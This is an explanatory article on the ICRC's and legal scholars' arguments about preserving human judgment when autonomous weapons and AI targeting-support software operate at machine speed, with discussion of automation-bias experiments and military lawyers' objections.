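# The ICRC and humanitarian-law scholars on keeping human judgment in machine-speed war

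## What has the ICRC said about human judgment and machine speed?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a Geneva-based humanitarian organisation founded in 1863, helps people caught up in armed conflict and promotes international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of war. IHL limits how the parties to a conflict may fight and protects people who are not fighting or have stopped. In 2011 the ICRC first raised public concerns about autonomous weapons, which strike targets that no person has individually chosen. It has since extended those concerns to software that recommends targets to human commanders. In both cases, it argues that the law requires a person to judge whether an attack is lawful, and that a machine can work so fast, or so far out of that person's sight, that no real judgment takes place.

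The ICRC is a private association under the Swiss Civil Code, and its 15 to 25 members are Swiss citizens. But according to the ICRC's *Our mandate and mission*, its mandate comes from the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which bind every state. The *Statutes of the International Committee of the Red Cross* require it to work for the "faithful application" of IHL and to "prepare any development thereof". Its role is limited to preparation because states adopt the treaties, as the ICRC (2017) explains in a guide to its role. The ICRC wrote the first drafts of the Geneva Conventions, and governments then discussed, altered and adopted them at diplomatic conferences.

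The ICRC can urge a ban on a weapon but cannot impose one. It does have influence. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Defense One (2021) that many states would probably "take their cues from the ICRC" on autonomous weapons. Readers of the ICRC's papers have to separate what it thinks the law already requires from what it would like states to add, because the two often appear in the same paragraph.

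### The rules an attacker has to apply

The ICRC (2017) lists distinction, proportionality and precautions as the basic rules on attacks. These rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, and are also customary law. The United States never joined the treaty but accepts many of its rules as custom.

Distinction means that an attacker may aim only at military targets, never at civilians or civilian objects. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation, gives the example of a barracks, which is military by its nature, and a clothing factory, which probably becomes a military target if the enemy stores weapons in it. Unlike the barracks, the factory could stop being a target within a day if the enemy moves the weapons out.

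Proportionality protects civilians near a lawful target. An attacker must not go ahead if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. A commander who brought down a full apartment block to kill one sniper on the roof would almost certainly break this rule. The test depends on what the commander could expect before the attack, not on how many people died.

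Precautions are the practical steps that make the other two rules work. Article 57 of the Protocol, which Queguiner quotes in a study of precautions, places the main ones on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do what is feasible to verify the target and must choose means that reduce civilian harm. A commander who wants to destroy an arms factory might strike at night, when the workers have gone home. The ICRC casebook on the law also lists a duty to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the law prohibits it. If a night shift turns up, the commander has to call off the strike. This duty continues after the order is given, and a person can fulfil it only if there is enough time to notice and act.

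### A weapon that fires and software that advises

The ICRC has set out most of its thinking about speed in two documents that deal largely with different machines: *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* (2019) and its position on autonomous weapons, issued with a background paper (ICRC, 2021).

In 2021 the ICRC defined an autonomous weapon system as one that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. After a person launches it or switches it on, it strikes when its sensors detect a match with a "target profile", a general pattern such as a vehicle's shape or heat. The user does not choose the specific target and may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, when or where. The ICRC's rule of thumb for identifying such a weapon is to ask whether a person chose the specific target. Autonomous weapons already in service include air-defence systems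 on warships, "active protection" systems that shoot at rockets approaching a tank, and loitering munitions that circle until they detect a radar. Many use simple rule-based software without AI.

An AI decision-support system analyses data and recommends a target or an action to a person, who decides. The ICRC describes such systems as an extension of the tools that armies already use for intelligence and surveillance. If the software itself initiates the attack, the ICRC treats it as an autonomous weapon. The same target-recognition program could be used in either kind of system. The distinction depends on whether the person really makes the decision, which is why speed matters.

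### The 2019 paper and "human speed"

In a June 2019 paper, the ICRC says that it does not oppose new technologies of warfare as such, and that greater precision may help to spare civilians. It sorts the military uses of AI and machine learning into three overlapping areas. The first is robotic systems, armed or unarmed, in the air, on land and at sea. The second is cyber and information warfare, where software might search an enemy's network for weaknesses, launch counter-attacks automatically or produce fake recordings. The third, which the ICRC calls perhaps the "most far-reaching", is decision-making about whom or what to attack, whom to detain and for how long, and what strategy to follow, even on nuclear weapons.

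In all of these cases, the ICRC holds that AI must "serve human actors, and augment human decision-makers, not replace them". Under IHL, people are the ones who must apply the law and answer for breaking it, so combatants cannot transfer the judgments it requires to software. The ICRC acknowledges an "inherent tension" between this principle and the tools themselves, since developers build them to do what people would otherwise do.

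It describes the gap in speed between humans and machines as another tension. It says that systems used in decision-making "may need to be designed and used to inform decision-making at 'human speed'" and should not accelerate decisions to a "machine speed" at which no person can intervene.

This is the ICRC's best-known sentence on the subject, and its claim is modest. In the same paragraph, the ICRC writes that the tools of war "must" enable combatants to fulfil their legal obligations, while a slower pace "may" be necessary to meet that requirement. The sentence also concerns software that informs a decision, not a weapon that fires by itself. When the ICRC repeats the point in its conclusions, it refers more broadly to "AI-enabled physical and digital systems", but still only to their possible need to inform decision-making at human speed. The paper gives no measure of human speed, such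 as a number of minutes per target or a maximum number of targets per day.

The ICRC also acknowledges that decision-support tools may improve compliance with the law. It writes that they "may enable better decisions by humans" through "quicker and more widespread" collection and analysis of information. Software that sifts a week of drone footage in a minute could leave a commander more time to think about what the footage shows, but problems arise when the commander has to decide as fast as the software works.

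The ICRC adds that the same outputs might also lead to worse decisions, because machine-learning systems are unpredictable, hard to explain and open to bias. It cites researchers who tricked an image classifier into labelling a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle. Slowing the classifier down would not have prevented that error, and the paper lists too little time to intervene as only one of several human problems, along with poor awareness of what the system is doing, excessive trust in its output (automation bias) and the temptation to shift responsibility to the machine. The *International Review of the Red Cross*, the ICRC's academic journal, published an edited version of the paper in March 2021.

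### The 2021 position on autonomous weapons

Two months after that reprint, on 12 May 2021, the ICRC went a good deal further on weapons. It recommended that states adopt new, legally binding rules:

- a prohibition on unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain;
- a prohibition on autonomous weapons that apply force against persons;
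- restrictions on all others, through limits on the type of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations of use, together with requirements for human supervision and timely intervention.

The ICRC is partly restating existing law when it argues for the ban on unpredictable weapons. Customary law already forbids weapons that an attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects an attacker cannot limit. The ICRC reasons that a user who cannot reasonably foresee what will trigger a strike is in that position. One of its examples is a weapon whose targeting criteria change during use because its software keeps learning.

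The ban on targeting people rests more heavily on ethics. A soldier who may lawfully shoot can still decide not to, and the ICRC argues that a sensor and an algorithm remove that possibility. It also argues on legal grounds that a person's status can change quickly. A fighter who surrenders or collapses from wounds is *hors de combat*, out of the fight, and the law forbids attacking them from that moment. People surrender and react to wounds in too many ways for a standard target profile to capture. As of 2021 the ICRC knew of no autonomous weapons in use against people apart from landmines, and it pointed to the treaty banning anti-personnel mines as a precedent.

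For the remaining weapons, the ICRC based its proposed limits on existing military practice. Armed forces mostly aimed such weapons at military objectives by nature, meaning inherently military objects such as warships, radars or incoming missiles. By contrast, one of two identical cars in the same district may have a military user and the other a civilian one, and the enemy may stop using a car between a weapon's launch and its strike. Armed forces also tended to keep the weapons in autonomous mode only for short periods, away from civilians and under an operator's supervision.

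The 2021 documents do not use the terms "human speed" or "machine speed", but the background paper lists faster targeting first among the military benefits that proponents claim. The ICRC accepts that this advantage is real but says it carries a risk of escalation and of losing control over the use of force. It later warns that growing speed and scale, together with reliance on AI, will reduce operators' capacity to make sense of information, "meaningfully deliberate on their choices" and act in time. This would also make it harder to hold anyone to account.

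None of the recommended limits explicitly restricts speed. The supervision requirement comes closest, because an operator cannot intervene if the weapon has finished before they can react. A state that took the requirement seriously would have to build in a delay or reduce the number of strikes that one person oversees. The limits on scale and duration cap how much force can follow from a single human decision, and so how far a weapon can get ahead of the person who launched it. Limits on targets and places hardly slow a weapon, but they make its speed more tolerable by confining it to objects whose legal status is stable and to areas without civilians.

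The ICRC's 2021 position is fundamentally about the gap between a human judgment and the strike that follows from it. High speed is one of several things that can widen that gap. This explains how the ICRC can press for strict rules and still leave room for a ship's gun that shoots down missiles faster than any sailor could, and why long delays worry it as much as haste does. The longer a weapon searches, and the wider the area, the more likely it is that the facts behind the launch decision have changed. On this reasoning, a munition that circles over a town for hours can pose a worse legal problem than a gun that reacts in a second.

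### From questions about control to a demand for rules

In 2019 the ICRC asked states what human control over weapons requires in practice: how much supervision, predictability and ability to deactivate, and what constraints on tasks, targets, time and space. It had urged internationally agreed limits since 2015 but had left open whether these should be law, policy standards or shared practice. In May 2021 it gave its own answers and said the limits should be law. It argued that existing IHL did not "hold all the answers" and that, without new rules, the growing use of autonomous weapons in cities, over wider areas and against more kinds of target could erode the protections civilians have now.

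The campaign group Article 36, in *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, welcomed the change as significant, both because the ICRC had concluded that new law was necessary and because of how the proposed rules were structured. Scharre saw the ICRC's position as a middle course that drew on both the total ban some advocacy groups wanted and the compliance with existing law the US government wanted. He predicted in the same Defense One report that the argument would move to the meaning of terms such as "unpredictable autonomous weapon".

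The ICRC has never asked for a ban on all autonomous weapons. It has asked for a treaty on them, but not for one on decision-support software, the subject of the "human speed" sentence, where its requests are looser. The ICRC's 2025 *Statement by the Red Cross* calls for a treaty on autonomous weapons, but on military AI in general it asks states only to preserve human control and judgment in decisions that put life, liberty and dignity at risk.

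The ICRC's tone on decision-support software has hardened. In the ICRC's *UN Security Council* statement, its chief legal officer, Cordula Droege, warned that the speed and scale of these systems, made worse by automation bias, might lead to "simple rubber-stamping by the human user". In 2019 the ICRC had treated it as a real possibility that AI would help armies obey the law, but Droege said bluntly that the most technologically sophisticated conflicts of the day had brought civilians widespread devastation and no better outcomes. Her observation is about whole wars, so it cannot show what the software contributed.

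### What the ICRC recommends in 2026

The ICRC's recommendations are still largely those of 2021. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, an advocacy paper of June 2026, the ICRC asks states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target humans directly. It asks them to restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration, situation and scale. It writes that the aim "is not to ban all autonomous weapons". The list omits supervision and timely deactivation, the part of the 2021 recommendations that bears most directly on speed, but the paper is so short that the omission may mean nothing.

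In the 2026 paper, the ICRC specifies that it wants a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. The proposal is modelled on the CCW protocol that prohibited blinding lasers before their use became widespread. According to Al-Monitor (2026), ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric and UN Secretary-General António Guterres called in 2023 for new rules by 2026, and renewed the appeal in August 2026. Days later, a working paper by the ICRC (2026) again urged a ban on targeting humans and a rule limiting targets to military objectives by nature.

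For decision-support systems, the ICRC still asks only in general terms that people keep control and judgment. The title of Spoljaric's address to the UN Security Council on 24 November 2026 (ICRC, 2026) is broad enough to cover both kinds of machine: no weapon, technology or method of war should put the fighting "beyond the limits of human control".

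## Why would speed undermine legal judgment?

The ICRC argues that machine speed can undermine legal judgment because the rules on attack bind people and require judgments that nobody can reduce to a formula. Such judgments take time and information. A weapon or program that works at machine speed can leave a person with too little of one or the other, and that person may then approve an attack without really judging it. Some military lawyers deny that the law requires a human judgment at all. Even if it does, the claim about speed needs qualification, because speed affects someone who launches an autonomous weapon quite differently from someone who approves a list of targets.

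### What the person has to judge

The ICRC's October 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, gives the fullest statement of the argument on weapons. States and armed groups are abstractions, the ICRC reasons, so the law can only work through human decisions. In its view, machines may carry out technical tasks, but a person has to determine that the attack is lawful and that the machine's processes are good enough to keep it lawful. In its 2024 report on the challenges facing IHL, the ICRC argued that the fair comparison is between a person who attacks with an autonomous weapon and a person who attacks with an ordinary one, and it rejected comparisons between a human decision to attack and the machine process that triggers a strike.

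Legal judgments often depend on things a sensor cannot detect. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A thief who wants to sell them keeps the law's protection, while one who wants to help the enemy loses it for as long as they take part in the fighting. Drone footage of the two might look identical. Even a white flag is ambiguous, because France and Belgium treat it as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk.

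Proportionality is harder still, because a commander must weigh civilian lives against military advantage, which have no common unit. Like the ICRC, *The law of targeting's mechanisation and objectivisation*, a chapter on how AI is changing the law itself, describes many targeting rules as open to interpretation and heavily dependent on context. It says the accepted standard is what a "reasonable commander" would do.

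Software can still do part of the work, and the ICRC acknowledges that some armed forces already use computers to estimate how many civilians an attack is likely to harm. A commander can then use that estimate to decide whether the harm would be excessive. The argument about speed concerns how much time the commander has left to make that decision.

### Judging every strike in advance

A commander using an ordinary weapon usually judges one attack on one target, but lawyers disagree even about when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC argues that each engagement is an attack that starts when a person activates the weapon, mainly because a human has to make the legal assessment and activation is the last point at which anyone can. It also cites the CCW's amended protocol on mines, under which several rules that normally govern attacks apply from the moment someone lays the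 mine.

The person who switches the weapon on therefore has to judge every strike it might make. They have to consider anyone or anything that could set it off, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active, and allow for any relevant change they could reasonably foresee. Military advantage changes as well as civilian risk. For example, destroying a radar may be worth a great deal during an air raid and very little a day later. The ICRC thinks a commander can manage such an assessment only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

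It illustrates the difficulty with a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front. (In the 2024 report, the ICRC made it a taxi.) The vehicle is a military objective only while the army is using it in this way. Suppose, to put hypothetical times on the story, that it is a bus:

- At 06:00 the bus is full of soldiers, and a commander launches a loitering munition that will strike any bus of that model on the road to the front during the next three hours.
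- At 07:00 the soldiers get off.
- At 07:30 the driver goes back to the usual route and picks up civilians.
- At 08:00 the munition finds the bus.

The bus has much the same shape, size and heat at 08:00 as at 06:00, so it still matches the target profile. The commander was right about the bus at launch, but the strike kills civilians in a civilian vehicle. Since anyone could have foreseen that a borrowed bus would go back to its route, the commander should not have launched the weapon on those terms. A one-hour limit would prevent this strike, but not a strike on another bus of the same model carrying families along the same road. A tank is less of a problem because it remains a military objective at 08:00, although civilians may have moved close to it. This is why the ICRC wants to confine autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature and to places without civilians.

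Nothing in this example happens fast, and a quicker weapon would have been safer because it would have struck at 06:01, while the soldiers were still on board. Speed becomes a problem after an autonomous weapon is activated, when a person may need to call off a strike that has turned out to be unlawful.

The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) lists what a person needs to supervise an autonomous weapon effectively, including situational awareness, enough time to intervene, and a way to do so, such as a communication link. If a weapon can make twenty strikes a minute and its supervisor takes thirty seconds to notice a mistake, ten strikes can happen before the supervisor responds. The ICRC considers supervision and the ability to deactivate an absolute minimum, but not a complete solution, because supervisors are prone to the same human failings as people who use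 decision-support software. It based these findings on a June 2018 meeting of independent experts and additional research, drawing on civilian experience with autonomous systems. Expert opinion of this kind can identify the conditions for good supervision, but a navy cannot use it to determine how many seconds a supervisor needs.

In the 2025 paper, the ICRC says that a commander cannot excuse a failure to take precautions by saying that the weapon was too fast to stop. If another feasible weapon would have let a person step in and reduce the harm to civilians, the rules on precautions may require the commander to use it. This obligation depends on what else was available and whether a pause would have helped any civilians, so it is not a general limit on speed.

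### When software proposes and a person approves

With decision-support software, the time pressure comes before the attack, while a person is still deciding. The ICRC's April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* identifies faster planning and decision-making as one of the main reasons armed forces buy these systems. The ICRC repeats its warning about escalation and adds that automation bias is strongest under pressure, which is normal in a wartime headquarters. An officer might then launch an attack based on the software's output alone, which is the rubber-stamping the ICRC also warned the Security Council about.

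Two features of the software make this worse. First, one program's output can become another's input. For example, one program finds a vehicle in drone footage, a second recommends a weapon and a third predicts how the enemy will respond. A mistake by the first passes through the other two, and the officer sees a finished recommendation with little sign of where it went wrong. Second, the training data can become outdated soon after a war begins, because each side changes its behaviour to surprise the other.

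*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites Jessica Dorsey, Marta Bo and Ingvild Bode among the scholars who also warn that badly integrated software could reduce operators to receiving its output instead of making decisions. The software has already chosen which target the operator sees and which facts come with it. Approving the target may take one click, while rejecting it requires the operator to find a reason, often in another source. Kahn and colleagues think critics too often blame the software for human error, unless an army's own procedures tell staff to follow recommendations without thinking.

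A hypothetical unit illustrates how pressure on reviewers builds. Its six reviewers each work ten hours a day, for a combined 3,600 minutes. The software is wrong about 5% of the targets it nominates, however many it produces.

| Targets nominated per day | Minutes of review per target | Wrong nominations to catch | Reviewers needed to keep 180 minutes per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 180 | 1 | 6 |
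| 100 | 36 | 5 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 50 | 300 |

At 1,000 targets a day, the reviewers have an average of 3.6 minutes to open each file, look at the images, check other intelligence and consider who else might be in the building. They are as careful as before, and the software is as accurate. A real unit could pass quickly over an isolated missile launcher and spend an hour on a house. The software could also improve, but its error rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.1% to leave the unit with one wrong nomination a day at this volume.

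The ICRC's submission ends with sixteen preliminary recommendations on decision-support systems, which are more practical than its general appeals to states. The ICRC recommends that users check the software's output against all other reasonably available intelligence, and that developers avoid interfaces that overwhelm people with information. The recommendation closest to a rule on speed concerns "tactical patience", the existing military practice of deliberately waiting before acting. The ICRC says armed forces "should consider" how to maintain it, perhaps by slowing down at certain points to leave time for deliberation, but does not specify which points or for how long.

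### What the experiments found

In the largest relevant experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five untimed practice rounds, each participant did ten more with a limit of either ten or seven seconds. In most rounds, participants then received advice, which might be wrong, from what the instructions described as an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

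People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate was about 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with a moderate amount and 16% among those with the most. A little knowledge of AI seems to make people more willing to follow its advice. The rate was about 3.5 percentage points higher in harder rounds, but those rounds combined less time with more heavily obscured aircraft, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of time pressure. Changing an answer was also not necessarily a mistake, because some of the advice was correct.

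Civilians taking an online survey are poor substitutes for soldiers, so in May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. The comparison used the easier rounds, where a careful participant could check the answer by eye. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, and the survey group in 9.0%.

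Those percentages look low partly because they include many trials in which the AI was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets would follow it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers controlled for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. Cadets also paid more attention to whether the adviser had been extensively tested. They switched in 8.5% of cases when it had and 4.6% when it had not, while the public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases.

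This is decent evidence that automation bias varies between groups, and it is consistent with the idea that training reduces the bias, although the experiment did not test training directly. It is much weaker evidence about how people behave in a targeting cell. The cadets were not serving officers, nobody's life depended on their answers, and the public sample dated from 2022. More importantly, every participant had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas someone reviewing a target list sees the machine's answer first and may never form an independent one. The study also could not measure errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine raised no alert.

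### What is known from recent wars

The wartime evidence is thinner on whether speed undermines legal judgment. Kahn and colleagues summarise earlier research on the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used the Maven Smart System, software that combines data and helps to identify targets. The research found that the corps, with twenty people, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand during the Iraq war. Kahn and colleagues also cite Bloomberg's reporting on the 2026 war that the United States and Israel fought against Iran. US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes rather than the hours or days it once took, and the software reportedly helped US forces to attack thousands of targets in a short period.

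These accounts support the claim that AI lets fewer people process more targets more quickly. They do not record how long a commander or lawyer then spent on each target, and someone may still spend an hour considering information that arrived in five minutes.

The evidence from Gaza is disputed. Early reports said that Israeli operators had only seconds to decide on strikes against people whom a system called Lavender had picked out from databases of suspected combatants. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, think this was probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence in a target commanders had decided to accept under Israel's rules of engagement. Their claim appears in a footnote and relies on a single newspaper investigation, so it does not settle the matter. If they are right, the most important decision was the choice of an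 acceptable level of confidence, and more time to review each name might have changed little. In its 2024 report, the ICRC makes the compatible point that software cannot repair an unlawful targeting policy and will probably spread its effects faster and more widely.

### Is speed itself the problem?

Missile defence suggests that speed does not always undermine legal judgment. The ICRC's proposed rules would not rule out a ship's automatic gun, whose crew can make the important judgments before it fires. The rule on precautions adds little when no slower weapon would save the ship.

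Even accepted defensive systems can kill the wrong people. Horowitz and Kahn recall two accidents in 2003 involving the Patriot, an American air-defence missile. Its automated tracking and its system for telling friend from foe contributed to the deaths of three people, as did an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the opposite happened when the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it. In both cases, the operators needed good grounds for trusting or doubting the machine, and enough time to use them.

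Fast analysis can also help. The ICRC has accepted since 2019 that it may lead to better decisions, and in 2025 it suggested using AI to track where civilians are and to recognise protected emblems. But commanders can use the time they save to deliberate or to pursue more targets, and an army that bought the software to outpace its enemy will be tempted to do the latter. Cordula Droege of the ICRC reminded the Security Council that promoters of chemical weapons in the First World War had presented them as more benign than artillery. That precedent is a reason to ask for evidence of the benefit, but it doesn't show whether a particular program delivers it.

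Short review time is therefore partly a staffing problem. The hypothetical unit could keep its 180 minutes per target by hiring another 294 reviewers, or by refusing to consider more than 20 targets a day. But higher volume increases the number of mistakes even if the quality of review never drops. Suppose the reviewers always miss 8.3% of wrong nominations, the rate that the model predicted for West Point cadets. The rate is only illustrative here, because it comes from a task involving aircraft silhouettes, not target files. At 20 targets a day, one wrong nomination gets through about every twelve days. At 1,000, about four get through every day. Each approval is as careful as before and the error rate has not changed, but many more civilians are at risk before anyone has had time to investigate the first mistake and correct its cause.

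Unpredictability is a separate problem that slowing down does little to solve. The ICRC distinguishes reliability, which is how often a system fails, from predictability, which is how well someone can know in advance how it will perform in a particular situation. A program could be right 999 times in 1,000 and its user could still have no idea which case will be the exception. A reviewer with three hours can at least compare the program's recommendation with other intelligence, but someone about to launch an autonomous weapon has no recommendation to check. The ICRC likens using such a weapon to firing blind if nobody can explain what will trigger it. Even with another hour to think, the commander could not work out what it will hit.

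## What do military lawyers object to, and how are they answered?

Lawyers who oppose new rules on autonomous weapons do so for different reasons. Some deny that IHL requires human judgment. Others accept that it does, but argue that engineers and commanders can exercise it long before a strike, so existing law is enough. Most of them write about autonomous weapons, and their arguments apply only partly to software that recommends targets to a person.

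### Lawful results without a human judge

Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor and former US Army lawyer, takes the most radical view, that the law does not currently require a person to select and engage targets. He reached this conclusion in *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error)* (2020), after examining what states had said in the UN talks and finding no consensus on such a requirement.

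Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, went through the rule on precautions clause by clause. Jensen reads the rule as requiring an analysis, so a machine that does the analysis well enough complies. Jensen would therefore hold weapons to the "best application possible" of the law rather than the "best application humanly possible".

Jensen quotes others with similar views. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in 2019 that human control can help an army to follow the law but "is not, and should not be, an end in itself". The Japanese scholar Masahiro Kurosaki calls the law's focus on humans a product of its history. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics of autonomous weapons misunderstand distinction. If the rule forbids only attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks, a weapon that can recognise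 only warships could comply on the open sea, even if it could not tell a farmer from a soldier.

The main reply relies on the treaty's wording. Article 57 places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which in 1977 could only have meant people. The drafters' argument over the phrase was about rank. Switzerland, for example, feared that it would burden junior officers with decisions that belonged to their superiors. Jensen uses this history to argue that responsibility extends from the high command to the people who develop and approve a weapon, leaving no gap in accountability. But everyone on that list is a person, so the ICRC can accept the whole list and still say that one of them always decides to launch, and that the decision needs a legal judgment.

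Other lawyers who see no need for a ban agree with the ICRC on this point. Charles Trumbull, then a US State Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity, writes in *Autonomous Weapons* (2020) that IHL imposes obligations on humans, who cannot delegate them to machines. The Norwegian paper *So Man Created Robot in His Own Image* also says that the law binds the person who uses the machine, and that the machine "does not become a commander".

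Jensen's argument from consensus is weak. States have not agreed on a new rule, but they are still bound by any treaty they have already accepted, and Germany and Greece already read the law as requiring a degree of human control. Jensen's argument about individual strikes is stronger, because no general rule of IHL explicitly requires a person to pick each target. But the ICRC says the person who activates the weapon must assess all the strikes it might make, so its position does not rely on such a rule. Under Jensen's approach, that person could instead rely on the weapon's own analysis, if it were good enough. In 2020 Jensen accepted that technology could not yet match human judgment, so this was mostly an argument about future weapons.

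### Judgment exercised in advance

Michael Schmitt, then head of the international law department at the US Naval War College, wrote *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013) in response to a Human Rights Watch report that had called for a ban on such weapons. He thought machines were unlikely to be able to assess military advantage reliably any time soon, but that people could do much of that work beforehand.

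In an attack on tanks, for example, a commander sets a conservative limit on the civilian harm acceptable in destroying one tank and programs it into the weapon. The weapon estimates the likely harm around each tank it finds and holds its fire if the estimate exceeds the limit. Its software might raise the limit somewhat for a concentration of tanks, which is a greater threat, and lower it for a single tank driving away from the front. Operators would also set how much doubt about a target's identity would prevent the weapon from firing. They would have to be able to change all these settings as the war developed.

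Schmitt interprets existing law fairly strictly. In his view, using an autonomous weapon is illegal if a weapon under human control would achieve the same result with less harm to civilians and no significant risk to its operator. The same reasoning gives him an argument against a ban, since the autonomous weapon might sometimes cause less harm.

Schmitt also accepts that a legal review before a weapon enters service generally cannot test proportionality, which depends on the circumstances of each attack. This limits how much judgment an army can move into design and testing. Even if a weapon can be used lawfully, whoever sends it out still has to judge the particular use.

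Trumbull focuses on the decision to deploy an autonomous weapon. According to The Regulatory Review's summary of the argument, *Autonomous Weapons Under International Humanitarian Law*, Trumbull admits that autonomy makes this decision harder to assess. The legal test is whether a commander acted reasonably on the information available, but a weapon that behaves unpredictably weakens the link between the decision and the strike. The relevant information is also scattered among programmers, testers, intelligence units, weather forecasters and the weapon's own sensors, which Trumbull calls a "distributed knowledge problem". Trumbull proposes that armed forces develop professional norms, rules of engagement and non-binding good practices as they gain experience. The ICRC responds to much the same difficulty by calling for a ban on unpredictable weapons.

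Human judgment is already scattered in ordinary air strikes. Merel Ekelhof (2018), in *Autonomous weapons*, a post on an ICRC blog that draws on work with more than fifty practitioners, follows an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound with satellite-guided bombs:

- Before take-off, other staff have chosen the compound, checked that it is a lawful target, estimated the civilian harm and recommended the weapon. The pilot receives the results in a briefing.
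- It is a cloudy night with heavy rain, so the pilot flies to the programmed coordinates without seeing the target.
- The computer suggests when to release the bomb. The pilot presses the switch, and the bomb steers itself.

The pilot never gathers intelligence or carries out a legal analysis. If control means that the person at the trigger weighs up the attack, this routine mission with a crewed aircraft may lack it. Ekelhof therefore proposes looking for "distributed control", spread over many people and stages.

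Lena Trabucco, a research fellow at American University in Washington, has since applied a similar idea to autonomous weapons. Her *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, published in Just Security, divides the work among developers, commanders and operators, and gives operators the least control. Operators may be unable to keep up with a weapon working at machine speed, which can make their power to intervene "more symbolic than substantive". A commander who limits the area, the time and the types of target may achieve more than an operator who tries to step in at the last moment. Trabucco adds that states should have to specify who exercises judgment, when and where.

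This is a good objection to anyone who wants a human to trigger every strike, but it has little force against the ICRC, which also places the main judgment before the strike. Ekelhof's bomb also differs from an autonomous weapon in an important way. The pilot did not assess the compound, but somebody did, and the bomb could not select a different building. When a loitering munition searches a district for anything that matches its target profile, the people involved have judged a category of target and a set of conditions, but they may have no file on the specific target it hits.

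The two sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests, but they still disagree about how tightly to limit that search and whether the limits should be law.

### "Appropriate" judgment or "meaningful" control?

The US government's answer is *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks, the United States explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because no fixed level suits every weapon and situation. An article in War on the Rocks points out that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, and says the directive should emphasize the judgment people make before they deploy one.

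US policy has come close to some of the ICRC's limits. Schmitt quotes the 2012 version of the directive, which let supervised autonomous weapons defend bases and vehicles against sudden attack but did not let them select people as targets. Weapons outside the listed categories needed approval from senior officials. Designers also had to ensure that a weapon finished its attacks within the time its commander intended, and otherwise stopped or asked for human input. This limit on duration is much like the ICRC's, except that the commander sets it.

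Campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the campaign group Article 36 with putting it at the centre of the debate, as a proposed legal requirement for individual attacks. Article 36 says that a person who presses a "fire" button on a computer's cue, without understanding the situation, has no real control. This test is hard to apply. Ekelhof's pilot, for example, could be said to have merely obeyed the computer, or to have made an informed decision because the briefing was sound.

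The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* argues that parts of the concept of meaningful human control repeat existing law. For example, one proposed element is that the attacker should have reliable information about the target, the place and the weapon's effects, which the law already requires.

The word "appropriate" is no clearer. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the ambiguous phrase when it revised the directive. Allies use similar language. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, cites Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The ICRC does not insist on one adjective. In a 2018 paper that Jensen quotes, it treated "meaningful", "effective" and "appropriate" control as alternatives, and asked whether the user's intention remained closely connected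 to what the weapon eventually did.

The choice between "judgment" and "control" matters more than the adjective attached to either word. A commander can finish exercising judgment when the weapon is launched, whereas "control" suggests that someone can still limit or stop it afterwards. A government that expects to lose contact with its weapons therefore has a reason to prefer "judgment".

The directive was still in force in July 2026. That month, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described a defence bill that would write the directive's standard of human judgment into law. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* noted that the bill did not specify what such judgment would involve. The administration wants to move faster. Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported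 a presidential order in June, and Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described preparations in December for a new command devoted to autonomous warfare.

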